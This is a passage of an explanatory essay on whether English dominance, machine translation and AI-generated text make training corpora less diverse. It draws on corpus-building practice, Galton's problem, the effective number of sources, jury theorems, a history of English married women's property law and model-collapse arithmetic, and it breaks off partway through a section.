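# How English dominance, machine translation and AI-written text could make future training corpora more alike

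## The worry and the terms it depends on

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a very large collection of text that developers gather mostly from the public web. What a model can write about marriage, money or good manners depends first on what that corpus contains.

Some researchers worry that the web is becoming a poorer source of different points of view. Much of it is in English, much of the rest may be machine-translated from English, and a growing part comes from language models. Vanmassenhove (2025) describes the worry in terms of a language's "tail", the many words and constructions that people rarely use. Her position paper, *Losing our Tail, Again*, argues that when generated text returns to the training data, rare forms and cultural nuance are at risk of disappearing,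 even in languages that are not themselves endangered.

Whether she is right depends on several factual questions that are easy to confuse with one another, on what a few terms mean, and on how a corpus is made.

### From web page to model

Most companies do not publish how they build their training data. One exception is K2-Horizon, a family of six models from Abu Dhabi. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released much of the models' training data, together with the code that built it (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). For languages other than English, the best-documented example is FineWeb2, an open collection covering more than 1,000 languages. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues describe step by step how they built it (*FineWeb2*, 2025).

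The work starts with a crawl, in which a program downloads a page, collects its links, downloads the linked pages and so on. The crawls most used for training come from Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation that publishes a new one roughly every month. The archive for October 2026 holds 2.16 billion pages. According to notices for older crawls, Common Crawl started from the home pages of the top 60 million hosts and domains, followed links for at most six steps, and added two or three million addresses of pages in 130 less-represented languages. A page that few sites link to can therefore stay out of the crawl unless someone submits its address. The foundation has asked native speakers to check the addresses it adds for small languages. Other software then extracts the running text from each page, and a block list removes adult sites.

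The next step is language identification, in which a small, fast program looks at the sequences of letters in a document and returns a language label with a confidence score. Pages in a language the program has no label for are dropped or labeled as another language. Penedo and colleagues set a separate minimum confidence score for each language, one standard deviation below that language's median score but never under 0.3 or over 0.9. Even so, when a small language has a large close relative, mislabeled pages from the relative sometimes make up more than 90% of what the program labels as the small language. FineWeb2 removes these pages using lists of words that are common in the small language and rare elsewhere. Labels can also be too coarse. Multilingual datasets tend to blur regional variants, which is why *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) collects web text from Portugal.

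Quality filtering removes pages that developers expect to make the model worse. Simple rules catch obvious rubbish, such as pages that repeat the same words or contain almost none of the language's most common words. Developers have to adjust these rules for each language, since a normal word length in German would be strange in Chinese. Many developers also use a trained classifier to score every page, which applies somebody's idea of good writing to billions of pages. The K2 Team ran three such classifiers over its web text and used the highest score each page received. For twelve of its languages, it used a version of FineWeb2 that keeps only the top-scoring tenth of documents.

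The web also contains many copies. Developers usually remove duplicates last, but Penedo and colleagues did so before filtering, using MinHash. This method cuts each document into overlapping runs of five words and reduces these to 14 groups of eight numbers. Two documents count as near-copies if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. If two documents share a fraction *s* of all the five-word runs found in either, the chance of detecting the pair is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴. This is about 77% when *s* is three quarters and about 5% when it is one half.

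This deduplication procedure removes repeated strings of words, not repeated content, and in FineWeb2 it compares texts within one language at a time. An English article and its translations into thirty languages will therefore normally all remain in the corpus.

Developers then decide on the mix, or how much of each kind of text the model will train on. They measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Four of the K2-Horizon models trained on 22 trillion tokens, about 7% of them multilingual text in 17 languages. The team had compared three candidate mixes by their predicted scores on 13 standard tests, all in English. All three mixes were 5% multilingual text, so the comparison could not show whether a larger share would have been better.

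Developers also deliberately add synthetic text at this stage. Language models wrote about 10 trillion of the tokens in K2-Horizon's pretraining, including solutions to mathematical problems, programming tasks and lesson plans. The multilingual part includes question-and-answer pairs that other developers generated from English web pages and translated into nine languages. So a developer could exclude every AI-written web page and still train largely on AI-written text.

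Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in the corpus, and its internal settings shift a little after every batch to make the actual token more likely. This stage uses most of the computing power and supplies most of the model's knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model answers people. Developers show it examples of good responses, or let it attempt tasks and reinforce the attempts that a person or a program scores highly. (The K2 Team places a "mid-training" stage between the two, with the same prediction task but more carefully chosen text; here it counts as part of pretraining.) Post-training can also make a model's answers more alike, whatever the corpus contained.

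### Native, translated and AI-written text

A low-resource language is one with little digital text available for training, however many people speak it. Researchers do not all use the term this way. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers that study such languages and found limited consensus on the meaning. Lack of data was the commonest criterion, but some papers pointed to a lack of speakers, experts or software tools. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, offer a usable scale, based on the number of words each language has in FineWeb2:

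| Tier | Words in FineWeb2 |
|---|---|
| Extreme-low-resource | up to 5 million |
| Low-resource | 5 million to 2 billion |
| Mid-resource | 2 billion to 100 billion |
| High-resource | more than 100 billion |

A language's number of speakers is a poor guide to its place on the scale. Icelandic has few speakers but a strong presence on the web, while Saraiki, spoken mainly in Pakistan, and Kituba, spoken in the Congo region, have millions of speakers but very little text.

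Native text is text that a person composed in the language in which it appears. Machine-translated text is text that software has translated from another language. AI-written text is text that a language model composed wholly or mostly. Synthetic text includes both machine-translated and AI-written text, and a document can be both, as the translated question-and-answer pairs in K2-Horizon are.

Some texts don't fit these categories. An essay that a person drafted and a chatbot polished falls between native and AI-written. A Bible that missionaries translated by hand is neither native nor synthetic. The Bible case matters because Penedo and colleagues found that, for many of the smallest languages, the available text consists almost entirely of pages from the Bible or Wikipedia.

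Linguists use the term translationese for the traces that translation tends to leave in a text. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, connect the idea to work by Gellerstam in 1986 and distinguish two sources of these traces. Translating has general effects, such as simpler wording and a habit of spelling out what the original left implicit. The source language also leaves marks, such as a word order that is grammatical in the new language but that a native writer would seldom choose. Researchers measure both kinds using sentence length, the frequency of small words such as pronouns, the order of word classes such as nouns and verbs, and the number of different words relative to the text's length. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) stresses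 that translationese is not in general a sign of poor quality.

A translation can be correct and still keep the cultural references of the original. In *Histoires Morales*, Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues (2025) used a language model to translate a set of English stories about right and wrong behaviour into French. When given a plain request, the model translated "John tips the employee a dollar for the help" as "John donne un pourboire d'un dollar à l'employé pour son aide." The French is correct, but the man is still called John and still pays in dollars. With more elaborate instructions, the model changed John to Jean and the dollar to a euro. Jean still tips the employee, however, and changing the name and currency does not address whether people in France would expect a tip in that situation.

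In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) make the same point about web pages in general, that their names, places, idioms and background knowledge still come from the English-speaking world after translation. Sometimes this is an oversight. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), on tests of how well models handle Icelandic, mentions a translated test whose American original asks schoolchildren why Nevada gets so little rain. Professional translators working on *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) deliberately kept the American setting of the test questions because the project needed the same questions in every language. Better translation software may well reduce translationese, but it would not by itself change a text's point of view.

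### Five claims that need separate tests

Stated in these terms, the worry is a chain of five claims. Each could be true while the next is false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. English holds a large share of the available text, and small languages hold little. Counts of pages, words or tokens per language bear on this directly, although they inherit every mistake of the language-identification program. They measure volume only. English pages by writers in Lagos, Delhi and Ohio all count as English, and they need not share an outlook.

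2. Much of what exists in small languages is translated from English. Researchers can look for passages that turn up in many languages at once, or test for translationese. Speakers who go through a site page by page can report what they find there. The difficult part is establishing which version came first, and whether a person or a program produced the other.

3. AI-written text is spreading, and it resembles itself. These are really two claims. Detection software applied to pages from different years bears on the spread, within the limits of the detector's accuracy. For the resemblance, one has to compare AI-written texts with each other and then with human texts on the same subjects. If AI-written text were spreading but as varied as what people write, there would be much less to worry about.

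4. Models trained on this mixture express fewer distinct perspectives. The cleanest evidence comes from training several models that differ only in their corpus. Such experiments are expensive, so they tend to use small models. Tests of finished models are easier to run; *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), for instance, measures the variety of distinct claims in models' free-text answers and compares it over time and across countries. But a finished model has also been through post-training, and a narrow range of answers does not reveal which stage narrowed it.

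5. People and models then write the next corpus under their influence. This claim closes the loop. Experiments can compare people who write with and without a chatbot, and dated collections of text can show whether public writing changed after chatbots arrived. Neither is quite enough, since the altered writing must also get through the next round of crawling and filtering in sufficient quantity to matter.

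*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop for beliefs, which models learn from people, repeat to people, and then learn again in reinforced form. Model collapse, the loss of rare content when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models, is a narrower process that does not need human readers. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026) suggests how the loop might run for a minority language, Hakka, a Chinese language with a large community in Taiwan. It predicts that if people write less Hakka and reuse more standardised synthetic text, later collections will cover less of the language's variation. The prediction is conditional, since human correction, public support or more varied collecting could interrupt the process. AI assistance might even lead to more writing in a minority language without much loss of variety.

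### Why anyone would want independent perspectives

Similar answers are not a fault in themselves. A question about the boiling point of water, for example, doesn't need a range of answers. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that post-training is supposed to make answers more accurate and less abusive, and that both aims reduce the range of likely outputs. The paper's concern is that people will encounter fewer points of view as they come to rely on AI for what they know.

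The case for independence starts from the fact that every society gets some things wrong without noticing. A model trained only on one society's texts may share its blind spots, and nothing else in the corpus would expose them. Texts from a society with a different history can contain objections or practices that the first society never considered. This would benefit others besides speakers of small languages. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) argues that losing deviant and minority views harms everyone, including the majority.

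One perspective can check another only if it does not derive from it. Qiu and colleagues describe how people count the same evidence twice when they take a model's opinion as independent confirmation of their own, though the model learned that opinion from them. Translation can produce the same error inside a corpus. If pages in thirty languages all come from one English original, finding the same judgment in all thirty is no better evidence for it than finding it once.

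## When two cultural sources count as independent

Anthropologists made this counting mistake long before language models existed. In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), Edward Tylor tabulated the marriage customs of roughly 350 peoples and counted which customs occurred together. Some peoples name a father after his child, as when the Bechuana in southern Africa called the missionary Moffat "father of Mary". Tylor found that this custom occurred 22 times alongside the custom of husbands living with their wives' families, where chance would have produced about 11. He took such figures as evidence of causes at work across all of humanity.

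Francis Galton, a statistician who heard Tylor present the paper, objected that some of these peoples might have borrowed or inherited their customs from one another. He called customs with a common source duplicate copies of the original, according to *Parasites and politics* (Bromham, Hua and colleagues, 2018). Suppose that 15 of the 22 peoples had inherited both customs from one ancestor. Tylor would then have had only eight separate cases, and the pattern might have been an accident of ancestry. Researchers who compare societies still call this Galton's problem.

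### Choosing societies that are less related

Murdock and White (1969), in *Standard Cross-Cultural Sample*, tried to choose societies that had influenced one another as little as possible. They started from more than 1,250 described societies, grouped those that contact or common descent had made similar, and generally took one society from each of about 200 groups, which left 186. Each entry refers to a particular community at a particular date. They usually chose the earliest date with good records because contact with Europeans had been making cultures everywhere more alike. They also left out the English, the French, the Spanish and five other colonizing peoples of Europe because they expected these peoples' customs to be reflected in the societies the colonizers had governed or sent missionaries to.

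Murdock and White then checked how independent the 186 societies in their sample were. They arranged the societies in a line, with geographical and cultural neighbours next to each other, and scored pairs for similarity in language, economy, political organization and rules of descent. Adjacent societies were much more alike than chance would predict. On the combined score, the excess similarity disappeared only between societies nine places apart. A sample free of historical influence could therefore hold only about 20 societies, which Murdock and White thought too few for reliable statistics. Native English speakers were also the main authorities on 62% of the societies, so a fairly uniform group of observers described even these carefully separated cases.

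A later check by Bromham and colleagues found that about half of the variables in the sample still show the effects of shared ancestry or proximity. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson, 2023) found that proximity and shared ancestry often explained more than half of the variation between modern countries in standard measures of economic development and cultural values. Of 50 highly cited articles on values, only 8% contained even one analysis that tried to correct for this.

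Cultural independence is better treated as a matter of degree. Trade, conquest, migration and religion connected societies for thousands of years before the web, so hardly any two large societies would qualify as independent if only complete separation counted. *From Text to Thought* uses the example of Italy and Spain, which researchers often count as separate cases although their languages share about 80% of their vocabulary. An Italian opinion probably adds less to a Spanish one than a Japanese opinion would, but it still adds something.

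### The effective number of sources

Survey statisticians have a formula for partial dependence, since people in one household or village tend to give similar answers. Suppose that *n* sources each estimate the same quantity, that their errors all have variance σ², and that the average correlation between the errors of any two sources is *r*. The variance of their average is then

(σ² / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

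If the sources were independent, the average of *m* of them would have variance σ²/*m*. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets the two expressions equal, for the case of yes-or-no votes, and solves for *m*. The result is the number of independent sources that would be as informative as the *n* dependent ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For 20 languages and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) = 20 / 2.9, or about 6.9. At a correlation of 0.5, it is 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r* and cannot exceed it.

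| Average correlation *r* | 20 languages | 100 languages | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

So even when sources are only modestly correlated, finding less related ones helps more than adding equally related ones. At *r* = 0.1, going from 20 languages to 100 adds the equivalent of just over two independent sources. Staying at 20 languages but halving the correlation to 0.05 adds more than three.

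The values of *r* here are illustrative. There is no agreed way to measure the correlation between the outlooks of two bodies of text, and it would differ from topic to topic. Danish and Swedish writers may be close to duplicates on parental leave but quite separate on nuclear power, which Sweden uses and Denmark never adopted. The formula gives an exact ratio of variances only if all sources have the same error variance, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out, and it describes an average that weights every source equally. With 19 copies of one text and one independent text, the average correlation is 0.9 and the effective number of sources is about 1.1, because the copies have 95% of the weight. A reader who recognized the copies and weighted them as one text would have two sources. This is one argument for removing or down-weighting duplicates in a training corpus,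 although a model does not actually average its documents.

If a translator puts one English page into 20 languages, *r* is 1 for any mistaken judgment on the page, so the effective number stays at 1. Averaging over the 20 versions would cancel many of the translator's own slips, but the result would still be the content of the English page, which may be wrong. A model may learn a good deal about how languages work from the corpus that Idahl and colleagues translated across 36 languages, without gaining an independent judgment on anything. A translator adds an independent judgment only by correcting the original or arguing with it in a note.

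The number of languages is also the wrong value for *n*. Spanish and Arabic are each used in many societies, and a text in a small language can be entirely conventional by the standards of a larger one. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), an audit of 242 datasets for testing models, notes that a native speaker can write a culturally shallow dataset, such as one made up of factual questions from Wikipedia. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) found that adding languages to training data brought diminishing returns in the share of culturally specific material. More languages widened the range of places that the material covered, but adding them purely by translation left its cultural diversity unchanged. Murdock and White's unit, a community at a particular date, seems closer to the right one to count, although few web pages include that information.

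### Majorities and shared mistakes

The case for consulting many sources usually rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and is right or wrong independently of the others. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 83% of the time in a group of 21 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

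Suppose we count an English page and its 20 translations as 21 voters. If the page has a 60% chance of being right, their unanimous verdict also has a 60% chance of being right. Dietrich and List (2004) prove a more general version in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. When all jurors judge from the same evidence, adding jurors raises the majority's reliability only up to the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

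Sources can also be dependent without copying each other. Voters in a secret ballot cannot influence each other's votes, but their errors will still be correlated if they share a language, a set of concepts or a method, since any of these can cause them all to make the same mistake. Writers who have never heard of one another can be dependent in the same way if they went through the same schools.

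Researchers can measure this effect in language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. If their errors had been independent, the majority answer should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about one item in eleven. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models with a lower average correlation of 0.206 were still equivalent to only 3.51 independent ones. These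 results don't give a value for human cultures, but they show how much unanimity can overstate the evidence behind it.

Sources can also agree because they are all right. Societies can agree that boiled water is safer to drink without having copied the idea from each other. Franz Boas, in his essay on the limitations of the comparative method, described customs that recur among peoples so scattered that a common origin seemed out of the question. The correlation in the formula is therefore a correlation between errors, and it must be calculated separately for cases with different true answers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows that otherwise, a model that is consistently correct appears to give answers that depend heavily on each other, when they depend only on the truth. Scholars who reconstruct the family tree of a medieval manuscript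 also rely on shared errors, because two scribes who made the same odd mistake probably worked from the same original, while a verse they both copied correctly could have come from different ones.

This works less well for moral questions, because there is no answer key for identifying the errors. One has to rely instead on historical evidence of who read, taught or ruled whom. Some philosophers also doubt that moral questions have correct answers, in which case Condorcet's theorem does not apply to them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the theorem requires only a standard that exists before the vote, even one that a society has constructed for itself.

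A more serious difficulty for simple vote-counting lies in the assumption that each voter is more often right than wrong.

If each society is right only 40% of the time on some question, a majority of 21 independent societies is right about 17% of the time, and adding more societies lowers that chance. Slavery was probably such a question for much of recorded history. A great many societies practised it and their writers mostly accepted it, so going with the majority would have given the wrong answer even if the societies were independent.

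### Objections from a distance

Another argument for outside views does not depend on counting. Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), held that people judge their own conduct properly only when they try to see it as an impartial spectator would. This takes some distance, because custom can make almost anything look normal. For example, Smith observed that the ancient Greek practice of leaving unwanted newborns to die was so familiar in Athens that even Plato and Aristotle approved of it.

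Smith's spectator is imaginary, however, and an Athenian would probably have imagined another Athenian. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, therefore stresses the need to hear from actual outsiders. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009) he contrasts "closed impartiality", in which only the members of a society judge its rules, with "open impartiality", in which people elsewhere are also heard. His main example of the closed kind is John Rawls's thought experiment, in which citizens choose principles of justice without knowing what position they will occupy. Their ignorance stops the rich from favouring the rich, but it doesn't correct a prejudice that rich and poor share.

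Open impartiality only requires people to examine what outsiders say, not to defer to them or give them a vote. A single good objection may be enough. Philo of Alexandria, a Jewish philosopher of the first century, condemned the abandonment of infants as murder when many of his neighbours accepted it. He wrote in Greek, so sorting a corpus by language would group his work with that of the people he was criticizing.

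### Married women's property in England

Under English common law, a woman's money, wages and goods became her husband's when she married, and he controlled her land and took the rents. She usually could not make a contract or sue in her own name. Wealthy families avoided some of this by putting property in trust, which most people could not afford. William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765–1769) became the standard account, wrote that husband and wife were one person in law. He thought the legal restrictions on wives were mostly for their protection, and took them as proof of how much English law favoured women.

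A corpus of legal writing from 1780 might include texts from England, Massachusetts, Virginia and Jamaica. The four would largely have agreed on this point, but not independently, because the colonies had taken the rule from England and a Philadelphia printer had reissued Blackstone's book. This is another case of Galton's problem, with statutes and treatises instead of marriage customs.

Ottoman texts would have added something, because under Islamic law a wife kept her own property. Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, whose husband was the British ambassador, wrote home in 1717 that rich Turkish wives controlled their own money and took it with them if they divorced. Her letters were published in 1763, two years before Blackstone's first volume. They showed English readers that a large and long-established empire let wives own property and that marriage survived there. The letters are weak evidence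 about Turkish women in general, since Montagu mixed mainly with the rich.

The same legal tradition allowed a man up to four wives, made divorce much easier for him than for her, and generally gave a daughter half of a son's share of an inheritance. Replacing the English texts with Ottoman ones would exchange one set of injustices for another. Reading both is more useful, because they differ on property and the reader has to ask why. Where they share a prejudice, nothing prompts the reader to question it. Legal writers in both places, nearly all of them men, assumed that the husband should head the household. Their errors on that question were probably highly correlated, even though neither group had copied its family law from the other.

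The English may not have needed the Ottoman example to see the objection to their own law. *The Hardships of the English Laws in Relation to Wives*, a 1735 pamphlet that historians attribute to Sarah Chapone, argued that wives were in some respects worse off than slaves. Chapone shared a language, a religion and a country with the law's defenders, but she saw it as one of the people it disadvantaged. On this question, that made her more independent of Blackstone than a lawyer in Boston was. Dissenters also know the details of the rule they attack, and opponents cannot dismiss them as ignorant foreigners. A corpus that kept Chapone's pamphlet would have contained the main objection without any foreign texts. But one pamphlet among many treatises may have very little weight, and some practices may leave no written dissent.

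Dissenters often lack proof that their alternative works. English campaigners for married women's property rights eventually got some from America, where New York and other states had begun to let wives keep their property. When a House of Commons committee took up the question in 1868, it heard evidence on how the American reforms had turned out. American law had started as a copy of English law, but by then it had diverged enough to provide new information. Parliament let wives keep their earnings in 1870 and all their property in 1882.

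## What happens to small languages when models train on model output

When models write part of the next training corpus, a language or view can be lost, because a model passes on only what it has learned and happens to generate again. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) made this problem widely known as model collapse. It describes an early stage, in which models lose rare content, and a late stage, in which their output narrows until it barely resembles the original data. Small languages and minority views are rare content in most corpora, so the damage to them would come in the early stage, while the model still seemed to work well otherwise.

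### One document in a thousand

The loss can happen even with a perfect model. Suppose one document in a corpus of 1,000 expresses a view that the others do not. A model learns these proportions exactly and writes 1,000 new documents, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of expressing the rare view. The developers then discard the old documents and train the next model on the new ones.

Each new document has a 0.999 chance of lacking the view, so the chance that all of them lack it is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model has no examples of the view in its training data and cannot write it, so the loss is permanent. There is also a 37% chance that exactly one document has the view and a 26% chance that two or more do. On average, the new corpus contains 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 document with the view, the same as before.

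The average number of documents containing the view stays at one in every later generation, because a model trained on *k* such documents produces *k* on average. But the chance that the view has disappeared can only rise with each generation.

| Generations | Chance that the view is gone | Average number of documents with the view | Average where it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 1 | 1.6 |
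| 2 | 53% | 1 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 73% | 1 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 84% | 1 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 98% | 1 | about 50 |
| No limit | 99.9% | 1 | 1,000 |

The two middle columns are compatible because the rare view becomes fairly common in the few cases where it survives. Shumailov and colleagues show that the process must end with a corpus in which every document is the same, and that each view's chance of being the one left equals its original share. The rare view therefore has a 0.1% chance of taking over and a 99.9% chance of disappearing.

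Population geneticists call this process Wright–Fisher drift, in which rare gene variants spread or vanish by luck alone. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, works out the mathematics for text. If a form has share *p* and the model produces *M* new items, the chance that the form is missing from all of them is (1 − *p*)^*M*. A few extra copies can therefore delay loss considerably. If the model produces 1,000 documents per generation, increasing a form's share from one document in 1,000 to ten lowers the chance of loss in a single generation from 37% to about 0.004%, though the chance of eventual loss is still 99%.

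### Adding human text every year

The result changes if people keep writing. Suppose that each generation lasts a year and that every new corpus contains 900 documents by the model and 100 by people. Let *x* be the view's current share of the corpus and *h* its share of what people write. Its expected share in the next corpus is then

0.9*x* + 0.1*h*.

If *h* is still 1 in 1,000, the view can disappear, but each year's human text has about a 10% chance of bringing it back. In the long run, it would be absent in roughly two years out of three. A small random supply of human writing therefore prevents permanent loss, but the view may still be missing when a particular model trains.

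Under the formula, the gap between *x* and *h* shrinks by a tenth each year, so the expected share approaches *h* no matter where it started. If someone ensures that one of the 100 human documents expresses the view every year, the view is never absent, and its expected share rises toward 1 in 100. If *x* is the share of a small language whose speakers have stopped publishing, *h* is zero and the expected share halves about every seven years. The total amount of human text is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on who writes it.

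*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) examines networks of models that learn from one another. Its theoretical results show that a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, provided that the other model learns only from stable sources. A model for a small language might therefore learn safely from generated text if the model that generates it keeps learning from native text.

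### Replacing old text or keeping it

Shumailov and colleagues also tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on English Wikipedia articles cut into blocks of 64 tokens, had it continue every block, and trained the next model on the continuations. Later models became worse at predicting real articles when none of the original text was kept, but the decline was minor when the researchers mixed in a random tenth of it each time. One ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The procedure may have exaggerated the effect, because searching for highly probable continuations, instead of drawing them at random, tends to leave out rare wording.

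Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned a different assumption, made in most earlier work, that each new batch of synthetic text replaces the text before it. They argued that text accumulates, so a new model can learn from the original documents plus everything that earlier models have written. The two results differ because of this assumption, but both sides agree that models decline when synthetic text replaces the original.

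Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained series of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model generated a new collection as large as the original, and the next model was trained from scratch on either the new collection alone or all the collections so far, including the original. Error on held-out stories rose with each generation when new text replaced old, but stayed level or fell when text accumulated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment tests the value of keeping the starting data but not the value of text by native speakers.

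The thousand-document example shows why. If all text is kept, the *n*th batch makes up only 1/*n* of the corpus. Its random errors therefore move the view's share by 1/*n* as much as they would if the batch were the whole corpus, and add 1/*n*² as much variance. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64, so the total variance stays limited however many batches are added. If each batch instead replaces the last, its errors count in full and accumulate over generations. If everything is kept, the view's share would average 0.1%, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 percentage points, and the original document would never disappear. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a bound of the same kind for the error of simple linear models.

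Adding more synthetic text does not make up for discarding the original. When the same team discarded the old stories but generated enough new ones to match the size of an accumulated collection, the models still got worse, though more slowly. The relevant sum is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) similarly concludes that when each generation trains only on synthetic data and the estimates are unbiased, the amount of data must grow faster than in proportion to the number of generations to prevent collapse.

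Accumulation is closer to practice than replacement. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that nobody deletes the internet after training a model. Meta trained its first Llama models on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion. But developers filter and deduplicate the accumulated text, so they do not train on all of it. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an intermediate case in which text accumulates and each model trains on a sample of it. In experiments, the average error seems to level off, although nobody had proved that it must. This case seems to describe company practice best. It is less reassuring for rare content than full accumulation, because a document can remain on the web and still be left out of the sample.

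### A shrinking share without a collapse

Average error is a poor measure of what happens to a small language. If 0.1% of the test text is in that language and the model's error on it doubles, the overall average rises by only about 0.1%. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Several of these definitions concern average error, and others concern the loss of rare content. The results in favour of keeping old data concern average error, and as far as Schaeffer and colleagues knew, nobody had worked out whether doing so also protects rare content.

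One of Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own experiments suggests that keeping the earlier data protects models only partly. They trained a series of image models, starting with 200,000 photographs of faces. When they replaced the earlier data with each model's output, the models ended up producing essentially one face. When they added the output to the earlier data instead, the models still produced both men and women but lost rarer details such as glasses.

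A language's share of a corpus can shrink even if no text disappears and no model gets worse. Suppose a corpus starts with a million human-written documents, 1,000 of them in a small language, and models add a million documents a year. If people mostly ask for text in large languages, perhaps only 200 of each year's new documents are in the small one. After nine years the corpus holds ten million documents, of which 2,800 are in the small language, so its share has fallen from 0.1% to 0.028%. A developer who trains on a random million of those documents would get about 280 in the small language, only about 100 of them written by people.

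The small language's share can also rise. If translation software adds 5,000 documents a year in that language, its share reaches 0.46%, but only about 2% of the corpus's text in the language is native. Counting documents by language would show the increase but miss how little of the text is native. Both cases leave out new human writing, which would slow the decline but not necessarily reverse it. Even if text accumulates, the human-written fraction of the total keeps shrinking when people write the same amount each year and models produce more.

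Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that small languages will probably be the first to face the problems of training on model output. Human writing online depends on money, equipment and internet access. Generating text is cheap, so the amount of AI-written text in a language may match its number of speakers more closely than human writing does. In the language of a poor community with many speakers, AI-written text could then overtake human text sooner than in English, even if there is less of it in total. Communities may also feel pressure to generate text in their own language to keep it visible in the combined data. This is a forecast, and Jarvis and colleagues also consider the possibility that AI use will spread in the same pattern as the rest of the web, in which case large languages might suffer first.

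A multilingual model usually answers in the user's language, such as Albanian, rather than picking one at random according to its training data. As long as people keep asking for a small language, this makes losing the whole language less likely than losing the rare view in the thousand-document example. It doesn't protect rare words or opinions within the language, which users have no reason to request.

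How long collapse takes also depends on the size of the language. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that in the resampling model, the expected number of generations before everything is identical is proportional to the number of documents multiplied by the entropy of the starting mix, a measure of how evenly it is spread. They estimate that with the quadrillion or so tokens of public text, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. Jarvis and colleagues object that this is little reassurance for a language with a few thousand documents. The estimate also does not describe the loss of rare content in a large corpus. In a corpus of 1,000 documents, two equally common views would coexist for about 1,400 generations on average, while a view found in a single document would usually be gone within about 15. Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose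 some rare content, but say the amount and speed are unclear.

### What repeated training does to language

Random drift leaves a rare form's expected share unchanged, but the usual ways of generating text lower it. Many systems apply a "temperature" below 1, which raises every probability to a power greater than one and rescales the results. If a model chose between two views this way at a temperature of 0.8, a view with a 1 in 1,000 chance would appear about once in 5,600 documents, and after a second round about once in 49,000. Another common setting, top-p, removes the least likely words at each step. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists low temperatures and strict top-p limits among the choices that cut rare material from a generated corpus.

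Translation software showed a similar bias before chatbots existed. English "president" can become *président* or *présidente* in French, and Vanmassenhove reports that systems used the masculine form disproportionately often. When she and her colleagues repeatedly trained systems on translated output, the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared. Repeated training can also introduce political bias. Jarvis and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, developed a bias towards right-leaning media after successive rounds of training that began with a politically balanced set of American articles.

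Early work covered language as a whole. According to *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a 2024 study by Yanzhu Guo and colleagues found that vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning all became less diverse over generations of training on synthetic text. The results of later experiments are more complicated.

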